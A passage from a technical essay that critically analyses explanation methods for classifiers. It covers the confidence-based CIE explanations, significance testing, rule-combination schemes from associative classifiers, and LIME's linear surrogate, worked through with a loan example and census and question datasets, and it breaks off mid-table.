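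A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. Fisher's exact test keeps the number of records with the itemset (*n*) and the number with the label (*M*) fixed and treats every way of distributing the itemset over the *N* records as equally likely. The probability of finding the label in at least *k* of the itemset's records is then

*p* = Σ<sub>*i* ≥ *k*</sub> C(*M*, *i*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *i*) / C(*N*, *n*),

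where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* records out of *a*. For an itemset that occurs once, in a record with the label, this is simply *M*/*N*.

Hämäläinen and Webb describe an imaginary database of 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have heart disease. Only one patient takes pine bark extract, and that patient does not have the disease, so the rule "pine bark extract, therefore no heart disease" has a confidence of 1 and the highest possible lift. Its *p*-value is 700/1,000, or 0.7, so the test rightly rejects the rule.

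"Ribavirin" is a harder case because its label is rare. If CIE counted 6,000 questions, the *p*-value is 34/6,000, or about 0.006, which would pass the common threshold of 0.01. But a text dataset contains many rare words. If 3,000 words occurred once each, chance alone would put about 17 of them in substance questions, each with a confidence of 1. Hämäläinen and Webb likewise note that with a threshold of 0.05, up to 500 of 10,000 spurious patterns can be expected to pass.

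The usual correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 3,000 tests, the threshold of 0.01 falls to about 0.000003. A word in two questions, both about substances, would still fail, with a *p*-value of about 0.00003, but a word in three such questions would pass. This standard is reasonable for "ribavirin", but it would also remove some rare words that the classifier relies on.

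*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) applies Fisher's test to patterns that describe where a classifier makes mistakes. It requires a *p*-value below 0.01 and, for lack of a suitable correction for multiple tests, also scores the surviving patterns by how much they help compress the data. SigDirect, an associative classifier that a later explanation method uses, tests for significance during its search.

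Showing the counts would help even without a correction. Kliegr and colleagues report that people, even psychologists with statistical training, give too much weight to the strength of evidence and too little to its amount. They recommend replacing "80%" with "80 out of 100" and giving the number of records as an absolute figure. "Ribavirin" would then score "1 out of 1", which looks much less impressive than 1.0. Their advice comes from general psychological research, not from tests with machine-learning rules.

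### Association with a label and use by the model

A reliable association can still involve a feature that the classifier ignores. In the loan data, the classifier never uses PAYSLIP, yet all 250 applications with both PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT are approved. The pair's confidence for "approve" is therefore 1.0, and its lift is 4, the highest possible for that label. The association would pass Fisher's test at any normal threshold.

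No calculation on these records could reveal the mistake. Suppose a second lender's classifier uses PAYSLIP where the first uses INCOME. The two classifiers give the same label to all 1,000 applicants, so every itemset has the same confidence for both. CIE must therefore produce the same explanations for both, and those explanations can't correctly identify the features that each classifier uses.

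If the data also included 100 applicants with a payslip and little debt but insufficient income, the first classifier would refuse them all, so the confidence of PAYSLIP with LOWDEBT would fall to 250/350, or 0.71, while that of INCOME with LOWDEBT would stay at 1.0. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and Anchors, can create such applicants artificially.

Removing unnecessary conditions is only a partial solution. In Hämäläinen and Webb's patient database, 40% of smokers have heart disease, as do 40% of smokers who drink coffee, so coffee adds nothing to the rule. The same comparison shows that PHONE adds nothing to INCOME and LOWDEBT. But it also shows that INCOME and PAYSLIP each add nothing once the other is in the rule. It can therefore justify dropping either one, and gives no reason to keep the one the classifier uses.

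Moradi and Samwald tend to interpret the scores as evidence of what a model has learned. The BioCIE explanation lists "combination chemotherapy" and small cell carcinoma of the lung, and they suggest from this that the classifier has learned to assign the label "treatment for disease" to texts that mention such diseases and treatments. They add that another classifier might react to the word "treatment" instead. But if both classifiers gave each text the same label, the medical concepts would have the same confidences for both.

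The Adult example has the same problem with a more sensitive feature. CIE's confidence of 0.891 for women is almost the same as the figure computed from the recorded incomes alone. A network trained without the sex column might also come close, by using occupation, marital status and working hours. The score shows that the network puts most women in the lower-income group, but not whether it would treat a man with the same record differently, which someone investigating discrimination would usually need to know.

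Confidence does not measure the effect of changing a feature. For the applicant with "yes" on all four features, INCOME and PAYSLIP both have confidence 0.5 for "approve". Changing INCOME to "no" turns the approval into a refusal, while changing PAYSLIP has no effect.

### One score for every record

CIE computes confidence over the whole dataset, so an itemset has the same score in every explanation that includes it. For example, INCOME scores 0.5 for "approve" both for applicants with little debt and for the rest, but this score is an average across the two groups and describes neither.

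The averaging can also hide effects in opposite directions. In Hämäläinen and Webb's database, 30% of patients have heart disease, and the share is the same among patients with stress. Their figures imply the following split by sex:

| | Women with heart disease | Men with heart disease | All with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 100 of 260 (38%) | 50 of 240 (21%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
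| No stress | 48 of 240 (20%) | 102 of 260 (39%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

If these were a classifier's labels instead of diagnoses, stress would be strong evidence for heart disease in a woman and against it in a man. But as a single item, stress would have a confidence of 0.30 and a lift of 1 in both explanations.

Larger itemsets make the score more local. For example, the pair "female and stress" has its own confidence of 0.385. The more items an itemset shares with the record being explained, the more closely the records behind its score resemble that record. But fewer records match a larger itemset, and eventually the only match may be the record being explained. CIE therefore has to trade locality against reliable counts, and its minimum confidence does not control this trade-off.

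### The model's probability and the case for counting

Many classifiers compute a probability for each label and assign the most probable one. CIE uses only the label. If a network gave every member of a group a probability of 0.51 for "low income", all would receive that label and the group's confidence would be 1. If it instead gave nine members in ten a probability of 0.99 and the rest 0.49, the confidence would fall to 0.9, even though the average probability would rise to 0.94. A confidence near 1 therefore does not mean that the model assigned a high probability to the label it predicted.

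Despite these limits, confidence has advantages. It describes labels that the classifier gave to real records, and anyone with access to the records can check it by counting. It involves no random sampling, so the same data always produce the same score. Moradi and Samwald mainly argue that it avoids unrealistic inputs, such as meaningless sentences in text. A classifier's outputs for such inputs may have little to do with how it classifies real people or documents.

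Confidence is also easy to read. When Moradi and Samwald asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields to rate explanations, participants commented that confidence was a straightforward measure of how strongly features and labels are related. But people can misunderstand something that is easy to read, and Kliegr and colleagues warn that they can misunderstand a rule even when they find it plausible.

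How much the limits matter depends on the purpose. A lender that only wants to predict which applicants its classifier will approve can use either PAYSLIP or INCOME, as long as the two keep occurring together. An applicant who wants to know whether a payslip would help needs the classifier's label for someone with a payslip but insufficient income, and the lender's data contain no such person.

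## Adding up matched itemsets to pick a label

To explain an input, CIE adds up the confidences of the stored itemsets that match it, separately for each label. Moradi and Samwald write the summed score of an explanation *E* for a label *C* as

score(*E*, *C*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> Confidence(*ci*<sub>*u*</sub>, *C*),

where the sum runs over the matched itemsets *ci*<sub>*u*</sub> stored for *C*. CIE then assigns the label with the highest total.

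CIE already has the black box's label, so this second label is a check on the explanation. If the two labels agree, the matched itemsets are at least possible reasons for the black box's decision. If they differ, the group of itemsets with the highest total favors a label that the black box did not choose.

One of the paper's examples is the TREC question "Where is Mile High Stadium?". A neural network correctly gave it the label for miscellaneous locations. With a minimum confidence of 0.6, CIE found matches for two labels:

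| Label | Matched itemsets and their confidences | Summed score |
|---|---|---|
| Other location | "where" 0.888, "stadium" 0.666, "where" with "stadium" 1.0 | 2.555 |
| Count | "mile" 0.666 | 0.666 |

The three confidences in the first row add up to 2.554. The paper gives 2.555, probably because the exact values are 8/9, 2/3 and 1. "Is" and "high" did not reach the minimum for any label, so they are not used in the explanation.

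### Runner-up labels, ties and inputs without a match

The published explanations show a runner-up label and its supporting itemsets next to the winning label. Moradi and Samwald present this as a way to see where a model's decisions are uncertain. In the stadium example, the user can see from the runner-up that "mile" usually occurs in questions whose answer is a number.

The scores in the second TREC example are much closer. The question asks which singer had "When the Moon Comes over the Mountain" as a theme song, so the correct label is the one for individual people. The network predicted the label for mountains. CIE gave the same label because "mountain" scored 0.666 for it, while "when" scored 0.661 for dates. The correct label does not appear in the explanation.

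CIE never uses the network's probabilities, so a gap of 0.005 doesn't show that the network was almost undecided. The gap may even reverse after a correction for small counts. If "mountain" occurs in only three questions, the base-rate correction described earlier lowers its score to about 0.41. "When" must occur in dozens of questions, so its score would fall only to about 0.64. CIE would then choose the label for dates and disagree with the network. A more cautious estimate of each word's confidence can therefore reduce fidelity.

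In their paper on disease and treatment texts, Moradi and Samwald add two rules for special cases. If two labels have the same total, CIE chooses the more frequent one. If no label has a total above zero, it chooses the most frequent label in the whole problem.

Ties are plausible in text. A word that occurs only once in the dataset has a confidence of 1 for the label it appears with, and two such words can appear with different labels.

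When an input matches no itemset, CIE assigns the most frequent label and gives an empty explanation. This happens on the loan classifier when the minimum confidence is 0.8. No item of the applicant with four "yes" answers reaches 0.8 for either label, so CIE assigns "refuse" without giving any reasons. It does the same for all 250 approved applicants but labels every refused applicant correctly, so its fidelity is again 75%. Fidelity is easier to interpret when reported with the number of inputs that matched nothing.

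### Why the total is not a probability

Summed scores are not probabilities, because they can exceed 1 and need not add up to 1 across all the labels. Dividing each total by the sum of the totals does not turn them into probabilities either. In the stadium example, this would give the location label 79%, but only 70% if the user limited itemsets to one word, even though neither the question nor the network had changed.

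The figure changes because CIE counts nested itemsets separately. "Where" and "stadium" each contribute once alone and again as a pair. If *m* items and all their combinations reach the minimum confidence, they contribute 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 itemsets, which is 3 for two items and 15 for four. Limiting itemset size reduces these numbers but does not remove the repetition.

The Adult data contain a clear case. They record education twice, once as a name and once as a number, so everyone with "some college" also has the number 10. CIE's list for the lower-income label includes these three itemsets:

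| Itemset | Confidence | Class support |
|---|---|---|
| Education level 9–12 | 0.818 | 0.672 |
| Some college | 0.817 | 0.243 |
| Education level 9–12 and some college | 0.817 | 0.243 |

The last two rows describe the same people, so someone with some college gets 2.452 towards the lower-income label for a single fact about their schooling. Working in an "other service" occupation contributes only 0.958 on its own, although it is a much stronger sign of a low income.

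Totals for different people are not comparable either. In one Adult example, the network correctly put a never-married 31-year-old in the lower-income group, and the explanation has five itemsets totaling 4.203. The person whom the network wrongly put in the same group has four itemsets totaling 3.099. Most of the difference comes from the extra itemset, since the average confidences per itemset are similar, at 0.84 and 0.77.

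### An irrelevant feature that changes the label

A label can also win simply because more itemsets match it. The loan classifier shows this when the minimum confidence is 0.5 and itemsets have at most three items. For the applicant with "yes" on all four features, the count is:

| Size | Itemsets for "approve" | Sum | Itemsets for "refuse" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | INCOME, LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP (0.5 each) | 1.5 | INCOME, LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP (0.5 each); PHONE (0.75) | 2.25 |
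| Two items | INCOME + LOWDEBT (1); PAYSLIP + LOWDEBT (1); INCOME + PAYSLIP (0.5) | 2.5 | INCOME + PAYSLIP (0.5); PHONE with INCOME, LOWDEBT or PAYSLIP (0.5 each) | 2.0 |
| Three items | INCOME + LOWDEBT + PAYSLIP (1) | 1.0 | INCOME + PAYSLIP + PHONE (0.5) | 0.5 |
| Total | 7 itemsets | 5.0 | 9 itemsets | 4.75 |

CIE gives the right label by a small margin. If the user limits itemsets to two items, the wrong label, "refuse", wins by 4.25 to 4.0. Removing PAYSLIP, which the classifier never uses, also makes "refuse" win, by 2.75 to 2.0. CIE's correct result therefore depends on counting the applicant's income twice, as both INCOME and PAYSLIP.

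Now suppose the lender also records EMAIL, meaning that the applicant has given an email address. Like PHONE, it is "yes" for half the applicants and has nothing to do with the label or the other features. The applicant has given an address. EMAIL has a confidence of 0.25 for "approve", which is below the minimum, so the total for "approve" stays at 5.0. For "refuse", it has a confidence of 0.75 and brings in nine new itemsets:

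- EMAIL alone adds 0.75.
- EMAIL with PHONE adds 0.75.
- EMAIL with INCOME, LOWDEBT or PAYSLIP adds three times 0.5, or 1.5.
- EMAIL with INCOME + PAYSLIP, INCOME + PHONE, LOWDEBT + PHONE or PAYSLIP + PHONE adds four times 0.5, or 2.0.

The total for "refuse" rises from 4.75 to 9.75, so CIE now labels the applicant "refuse", although the unchanged classifier still approves the loan. CIE makes the same error for every approved applicant, whether or not they gave an email address, because EMAIL = no has the same confidences as EMAIL = yes. Its fidelity drops from 100% to 75%. With ten irrelevant features in all, the totals would be 5.0 for "approve" and 220.75 for "refuse".

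Only "refuse" gains, because the confidences of PHONE and EMAIL equal the base rates, and only the base rate for "refuse" reaches the minimum. The subset condition therefore lets PHONE and EMAIL join larger itemsets for "refuse" but not for "approve".

Lowering the minimum to 0.25 lets them count for both labels. "Approve" then wins by 15.25 to 9.75 with PHONE and EMAIL in the data, but "refuse" wins again, by 67.25 to 61.75, when there are six irrelevant features.

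The problem is most likely when one label is common, as in the Adult data, and least likely with many labels, as in TREC.

### How associative classifiers combine rules

Before CIE, associative classifiers also had to choose between labels, because a new record often matches rules for different ones. Their ways of combining rules avoid some of the problems with a plain sum.

CBA, the classifier by Liu and colleagues, uses only the most confident matching rule. It breaks ties in confidence by choosing the rule with higher support, and if support is also equal, the rule it found first. If no rule matches, CBA defaults to the most common label among the training records that its selected rules do not cover, whereas CIE defaults to the most common label overall.

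Because only one rule counts, nested itemsets and the number of matches can't affect the result. For the loan applicant, the highest confidence is 1 for "approve" and 0.75 for "refuse", however many irrelevant features the lender adds. But the method assumes that the most confident rule is also the most reliable. Without a minimum support, a word that occurs once in the dataset could decide the label.

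Relying on a single rule to pick a label can mislead, even when the rule is well supported. *CMAR*, by Li, Han and Pei, describes a bank customer who has no job, immigrated as an investor and owns substantial assets overseas. The rule for people without a job predicts a low credit limit with 95% confidence. The rules for investors and for overseas assets predict a high limit with 93% and 91% confidence, and each is based on more customers. CBA follows the first rule, but Li and colleagues consider the other two together more reliable.

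**Weighted chi-square.** Their own classifier, CMAR, groups the matching rules by label and gives each group a score. It uses chi-square (χ²), a measure of how far the counts for an itemset and a label depart from what independence would predict. Adding up the χ² values would favour rare labels. In another of their examples, the rule that people without a job do not get a credit card has a higher χ² than the rule that people with a university education do. Yet the second rule has 99.5% confidence and applies to more people. CMAR therefore multiplies each χ² by its ratio to the highest value it could have reached, given how common the itemset and the label are:

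group score = Σ χ² × (χ² / max χ²).

Before this step, CMAR removes every rule whose itemset does not make its label more likely. This alone solves the problem with irrelevant features in the loan data. The "refuse" rules that match the approved applicant have a confidence of at most 0.75, which is no higher than the base rate, so CMAR would remove them all and leave only rules for "approve".

CMAR also removes a rule if a more general one ranks higher, which reduces double counting. However, it would keep both INCOME + LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP + LOWDEBT, although they describe the same applicants. Li and colleagues say that such a measure is hard to justify theoretically, and they chose the one that worked best in experiments.

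Yin and Han's *CPAR* corrects each rule's confidence with the Laplace formula, averages the corrected values of the best *k* matching rules for each label, and picks the label with the highest average. The paper gives two reasons for not using all the rules: labels have different numbers of rules, and weak rules should not count when there are enough strong ones. It uses *k* = 5 in its experiments.

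With *k* = 5, the average for the loan applicant is 0.80 for "approve" and 0.55 for "refuse". EMAIL raises the average for "refuse" to 0.65, and more irrelevant features can't raise it above 0.75, so the label stays "approve". But with *k* = 10, "approve" has only seven itemsets, which average 0.71. Four irrelevant features, counting PHONE, are then enough to give "refuse" ten itemsets with scores of about 0.75, which changes the label to "refuse". Averaging also gives a label no extra credit for having several independent pieces of evidence, so five rules with a confidence of 0.8 give the same result as one.

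Dong, Zhang and colleagues (1999) introduced CAEP, which adds up the strengths of all matching patterns, as CIE does, but then adjusts the totals relative to other records. It uses emerging patterns, which are itemsets that are much more common in one class than in the others. A pattern's growth rate is the ratio of its support in that class to its support in the others. A pattern counts for more if it has a high growth rate and is common in its class.

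The CAEP patent, *Method and apparatus for classification of data by aggregating emerging patterns*, explains that with a plain total, records often score higher for a class with more patterns, even when they belong to another class. In its example, one record matches two patterns for one class and ten for the other, and seven of the ten contain the same item. CAEP divides each class's total by a base score, such as the median total among that class's training records.

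The same adjustment works for CIE's totals on the loan classifier. All approved applicants have a total of 5.0 for "approve", so the all-yes applicant has a relative score of 1. Refused applicants have totals of 10.75, 12.75 or 13.75 for "refuse", depending on which conditions they fail, with a median of 12.75. The all-yes applicant's total for "refuse" is 4.75, which gives a relative score of 0.37. With EMAIL, the median rises to 22.25 and the relative score is 0.44. Irrelevant features also raise the totals of typical refused applicants, so dividing by the median largely cancels their effect.

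This method assumes that a record should get the label for which its total is most typical. It needs the totals of all the other records to establish what is typical, and a user can no longer check the result by adding up the numbers in the explanation.

**Naive Bayes.** The remaining method turns confidences into a probability. It starts from the base rate of the label and lets each item change the odds. The weight of evidence is the change an item makes to the log-odds of the label. For an item with confidence *c* and a label with base rate *p*, it is

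*w* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This is also the logarithm of the item's growth rate, the ratio that CAEP uses to find its patterns. An item whose confidence equals the base rate has a weight of 0, so irrelevant features have no effect. The log-odds of the label are then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + ...

The sum is correct if the items are independent among the records with the label and among the records without it. When items overlap, naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once, as CIE does. In the loan data, the odds of approval start at 1 to 3. INCOME, LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP each triple the odds, and PHONE leaves them unchanged. The result is 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. Without PAYSLIP, which adds no information, the probability would be 75%. The classifier approves every such applicant.

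A confidence of exactly 1 also has an infinite weight in naive Bayes, so a single rare word would outweigh everything else. Naive Bayes therefore needs a correction for small counts, which CIE's sum does not require.

The table shows the results of all six methods for the applicant whose answers are all "yes". The naive Bayes figures use single items, and the others use the itemsets that CIE finds with a minimum confidence of 0.5.

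| Method | "Approve" and "refuse" with PHONE | "Approve" and "refuse" with PHONE and EMAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of confidences (CIE) | 5.0 and 4.75 | 5.0 and 9.75 |
| Highest confidence (CBA) | 1.0 and 0.75 | 1.0 and 0.75 |
| Weighted chi-square (CMAR) | Only "approve" has rules left | Only "approve" has rules left |
| Average of the best five (CPAR) | 0.80 and 0.55 | 0.80 and 0.65 |
| Total relative to the class median (CAEP) | 1.00 and 0.37 | 1.00 and 0.44 |
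| Naive Bayes probability | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

### How well the methods predict

The choice of combination method seems to matter less on real data. Yin and Han compared three associative classifiers, CBA, CMAR and CPAR, on 26 standard datasets. Average accuracy was 84.7% for CBA and 85.2% for both CMAR and CPAR, compared with 83.3% for C4.5, which builds decision trees. But all three associative classifiers select or prune their rules before combining them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the combination method.

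Sulzmann and Fürnkranz, in *A Comparison of Techniques for Selecting and Combining Class Association Rules*, did isolate it by applying several methods to the same rules on ten datasets. Their weighted vote is close to CIE's sum: each matching rule contributes its Laplace-corrected confidence to its label. It had the highest average accuracy:

| Method | Average accuracy with all rules |
|---|---|
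| Weighted vote | 77.0% |
| Best single rule | 75.2% |
| Number of matching rules | 74.0% |
| Bayesian combination | 72.0% |

The differences between these four were not statistically significant, so adding up confidences is a reasonable way to predict labels, even though it has no theoretical basis.

The result does not apply directly to CIE, because Sulzmann and Fürnkranz restricted which itemsets they used. They required each itemset to occur in at least 3% of the records of a class, which removes most coincidental associations. They also used only closed itemsets, meaning those that match fewer records if any item is added. In the loan data, INCOME alone is not closed, because everyone with a sufficient income also has a payslip. Only itemsets with both INCOME and PAYSLIP would be used, so the applicant's income would no longer count several times under different names.

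The test was also not quite fair to naive Bayes. Bayes' theorem needs the probability of a rule's itemset given the label, which is its class support. According to the paper's description, Sulzmann and Fürnkranz instead divided the number of matching records with the label by the number of all matching records, which gives the confidence. Multiplying confidences favours common labels again with every rule. This can't be the only reason for the low average, because the mistake makes no difference on the Iris dataset, where the three classes are equally common. The Bayesian combination still reached only 58% there, compared with 91% for the weighted vote. Overlap among the rules may be another reason, since naive Bayes treats the rules as independent.

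### A census record that the sum and naive Bayes label differently

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in the Adult record of the person who earned more than $50,000 but whom the neural network put in the lower-income group. CIE's explanation lists four items for the lower-income label and two for the higher-income label. Every simple way of combining the confidences favours the lower-income label:

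| | $50,000 or less | More than $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.099 | 1.161 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.581 |
| Maximum | 0.818 | 0.625 |

The lower-income label has a base rate of 0.76, so four items unrelated to income would sum to 3.04. The four items in the explanation sum to only 0.06 more. For the higher-income label, two unrelated items would sum to 0.48, well below the explanation's 1.161.

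Weight of evidence takes this into account. The next table gives each item's weight for the higher-income label, again with a base rate of 0.76 for the lower-income label.

| Item | Confidence in the explanation | Weight for more than $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Education level 9–12 | 0.818 for the lower label | −0.35 |
| No capital loss | 0.774 for the lower label | −0.08 |
| Native country is the United States | 0.755 for the lower label | +0.03 |
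| Associate degree (academic) | 0.752 for the lower label | +0.04 |
| Capital gain of at least $1,001 | 0.625 for the higher label | +1.66 |
| Self-employed, incorporated | 0.536 for the higher label | +1.30 |

The weights add up to 2.60. This raises the log-odds of the higher-income label from ln(0.24/0.76), or −1.15, to 1.45, which is a probability of about 81%. Multiplying the confidences as Sulzmann and Fürnkranz describe would instead give the lower-income label a probability of more than 99%.

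The base rate of 0.76 is again the share of lower incomes in the recorded data, because Moradi and Samwald do not report the share among the network's own labels. The conclusion holds for a range of values, since naive Bayes favours the higher-income label whenever the lower-income base rate is above about 0.70.

The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. Owners of incorporated businesses may well be more likely to have capital gains, and if so, the two largest weights partly count the same evidence. If the self-employment item added no evidence beyond the capital gain, the probability of a high income would fall from 81% to 54%. If the self-employment item counted but the capital gain did not, the probability would be 45%, and naive Bayes would also choose the lower-income label.

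The sum matches the network's answer here, so it succeeds on fidelity, while naive Bayes fails even though it gives the person's true income group. But the sum succeeds largely because it favors the common label. Its four items, taken together, hardly distinguish this person from anyone else in the data, so they are unlikely to be the reasons for the network's answer.

The published explanation also seems incomplete. With two labels, an item's confidences add up to 1, so every item must reach the minimum of 0.5 for at least one label. The explanation should therefore list all 14 of the person's items, along with any larger itemsets that qualify, but it lists only six single items. The missing items include being married and working in sales. The printed totals count only the listed items, and Moradi and Samwald do not explain how they chose those items. The missing items could change the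 result of either method.

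## LIME and the linear model it fits around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains a label with a sum, but it gets its numbers by fitting a linear model instead of counting existing records. It makes thousands of altered copies of one input, queries the black box on each and fits the model to the outputs. The model's coefficients are the explanation.

### The procedure

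The method of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Describe the input by yes-or-no components that a person can understand, such as "this word is present" or "income is in this range". For the original input, every component is 1.
2. Make perturbed inputs by switching randomly chosen components to 0.
3. Query the black box on each perturbed input. The output is the probability of the label, or simply 1 or 0 if the classifier gives no probabilities.
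4. Give each perturbed input a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs.

The components in a LIME explanation can differ from the features that the classifier uses. For example, a text classifier may use long lists of numbers that a reader cannot interpret, while the explanation refers only to words.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate model *g* that minimises

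L(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the black box, *x* is the original input, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed inputs *z*:

L(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes *z*. The weight comes from a function called the kernel,

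π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The penalty Ω is zero if *g* has at most *K* non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best set of *K* components exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the chosen components again by least squares.

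Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of this design. The components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro" does not depend on any one patch of the picture. The model may also be strongly non-linear even close to the input, and then no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the black box on the perturbed inputs and showing the result to the user.

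### Tables and texts

The standard software perturbs tables and texts in different ways. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default for tables with numerical features. LIME divides each feature into four ranges, each with a quarter of the records in a reference dataset. To make an artificial record, it picks one of the four ranges at random for every feature and draws a value from inside that range. A component is 1 if the artificial record falls in the same range as the original. The weight depends only on the number *m* of features that fall in a different range:

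weight = exp(−*m* / (2ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width. The software makes 5,000 artificial records. It picks each feature's range independently, so even a strong correlation in the reference dataset leaves no trace in the sample. Without feature selection, the final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, but with 5,000 records the penalty is too weak to matter.

For texts, LIME deletes words. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, it first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words at random. Every occurrence of a chosen word disappears. If *s* is the share of distinct words deleted, the weight is

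exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*))² / (2ν²)),

with a default ν of 0.25. A text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. Since LIME never adds words, its explanation cannot mention a word that the text does not contain.

### The loan applicant

The applicant with "yes" on all four features illustrates how LIME's linear model represents a rule with two conditions. Suppose LIME varies each feature independently, with both values equally likely, and gives every artificial applicant the same weight. All sixteen combinations then occur equally often, including the eight that never appear in the lender's data.

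With independent features and equal weights, a feature's coefficient is the average output of the classifier when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. The classifier approves half of the artificial applicants with sufficient income and none of those without it, so INCOME has a coefficient of 0.5, as does LOWDEBT for the same reason. It approves a quarter of the applicants with a payslip and a quarter of those without, so PAYSLIP has a coefficient of 0, as does PHONE. The average prediction must equal the share of approvals, 0.25, so the intercept is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.25.

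| INCOME | LOWDEBT | Classifier's output for "approve" | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 |

LIME correctly gives the payslip no weight, which CIE could not do. With a cut-off at 0.5, the linear model assigns the right label to all sixteen combinations. But each value it predicts is off by 0.25, and the explanation shows two separate contributions although the classifier uses one joint condition.

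The coefficients alone do not show this. They would also be 0.5 and 0.5 for a lender that approved anyone with *either* a sufficient income or little debt, and for one whose model added 0.5 to the probability of approval for each condition met. The three linear fits differ only in their intercepts, which are −0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the usual display of LIME's results leaves out the intercept.

Now let the kernel favour nearby samples, so that after weighting each feature keeps the applicant's value with probability *q*. The share of approvals is then *q* among samples with sufficient income, because LOWDEBT is "yes" with that probability, and still 0 among the rest. Both coefficients are therefore *q*, and the intercept is *q*² − *q*² − *q*² = −*q*².

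| *q* | INCOME | LOWDEBT | Intercept | Prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.99 |

The coefficients of PAYSLIP and PHONE stay at 0 throughout. The other two depend on a LIME setting as well as on the classifier, so a coefficient of 0.5 does not mean that income counts for half of the decision. A narrow kernel does help distinguish the three lenders. At *q* = 0.9, both coefficients are 0.9 for the lender that requires both conditions, 0.1 for the one that accepts either, and 0.5 for the one that adds them.

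The linear model approximates longer rules less accurately. If the classifier requires *k* conditions, each coefficient is *q*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. With five conditions and equal weights, each coefficient is about 0.06, and the linear model predicts 0.19 for an applicant whom the classifier approves.

### What the coefficients estimate

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients for tabular data approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the black box's average output when the feature is in the same range as in the original input, minus its average output when the feature is in any other range. The other features vary independently in both cases. The loan applicant example used the same calculation with only two ranges.

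LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that the model never uses, whatever the model and the kernel width. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs, so we can work out a random forest's explanation tree by tree. Both properties are good reasons to trust LIME more than a list of confidences for judging whether a model uses a feature at all.

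Using ranges also has drawbacks. Two people whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, even if the model treats them differently. The number of ranges can also make a feature disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model whose features were spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained an input near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four ranges, but all close to zero with five. This happened because the input then lay in the central range, where the model's average output is the same as its average over the other four ranges.

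Garreau and von Luxburg had already shown in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that, for a linear black box, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the factor of proportionality differs between features. Their analysis weights samples by their actual distance from the input instead of by the number of changed ranges. In one experiment, the model was 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, and eight other features had no effect. LIME correctly gave those eight coefficients of about zero, but it gave the first two 11.4 and −4.1, although they mattered equally. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients, and they show that even for a linear model the surrogate's prediction at the input is generally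 wrong.

Mardaoui and Garreau's results for text are similar. If the model checks whether *p* particular words are all present, those words get large coefficients and the rest get coefficients near zero. For long texts and a wide kernel, their formulas give each of the *p* words a coefficient of about

6 / ((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)),

which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. They tested a small decision tree on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. The tree's output was 1 if the review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs, all three words stood out, and "food" had the largest coefficient, as it should, because it was sufficient on its own.

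The guarantee behind these formulas is weak at the default settings, because the number of samples that the proof requires includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which exceeds 10<sup>69</sup> when ν is 0.25. The evidence that the formulas hold with 5,000 samples comes from the experiments, whose results closely matched the theory.

### How local the neighbourhood is

Published descriptions of the default kernel width for tables differ. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75*d*) for *d* features, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give ¾√*d*. Both are so wide that, under the weight formula for tables, an artificial record that differs from the original in every feature still gets 51% or 41%, respectively, of the weight of one that differs in none. For the loan applicant, *q* is 0.54 or 0.56, barely more than with equal weights. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that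 the default is not truly local.

With equal weights, LIME fits the same linear model for every applicant and only restates it in terms of each applicant's own values. The table shows the coefficients of those values for the label "approve".

| Applicant's INCOME and LOWDEBT | Equal weights (*q* = 0.5) | Narrow kernel (*q* = 0.9) |
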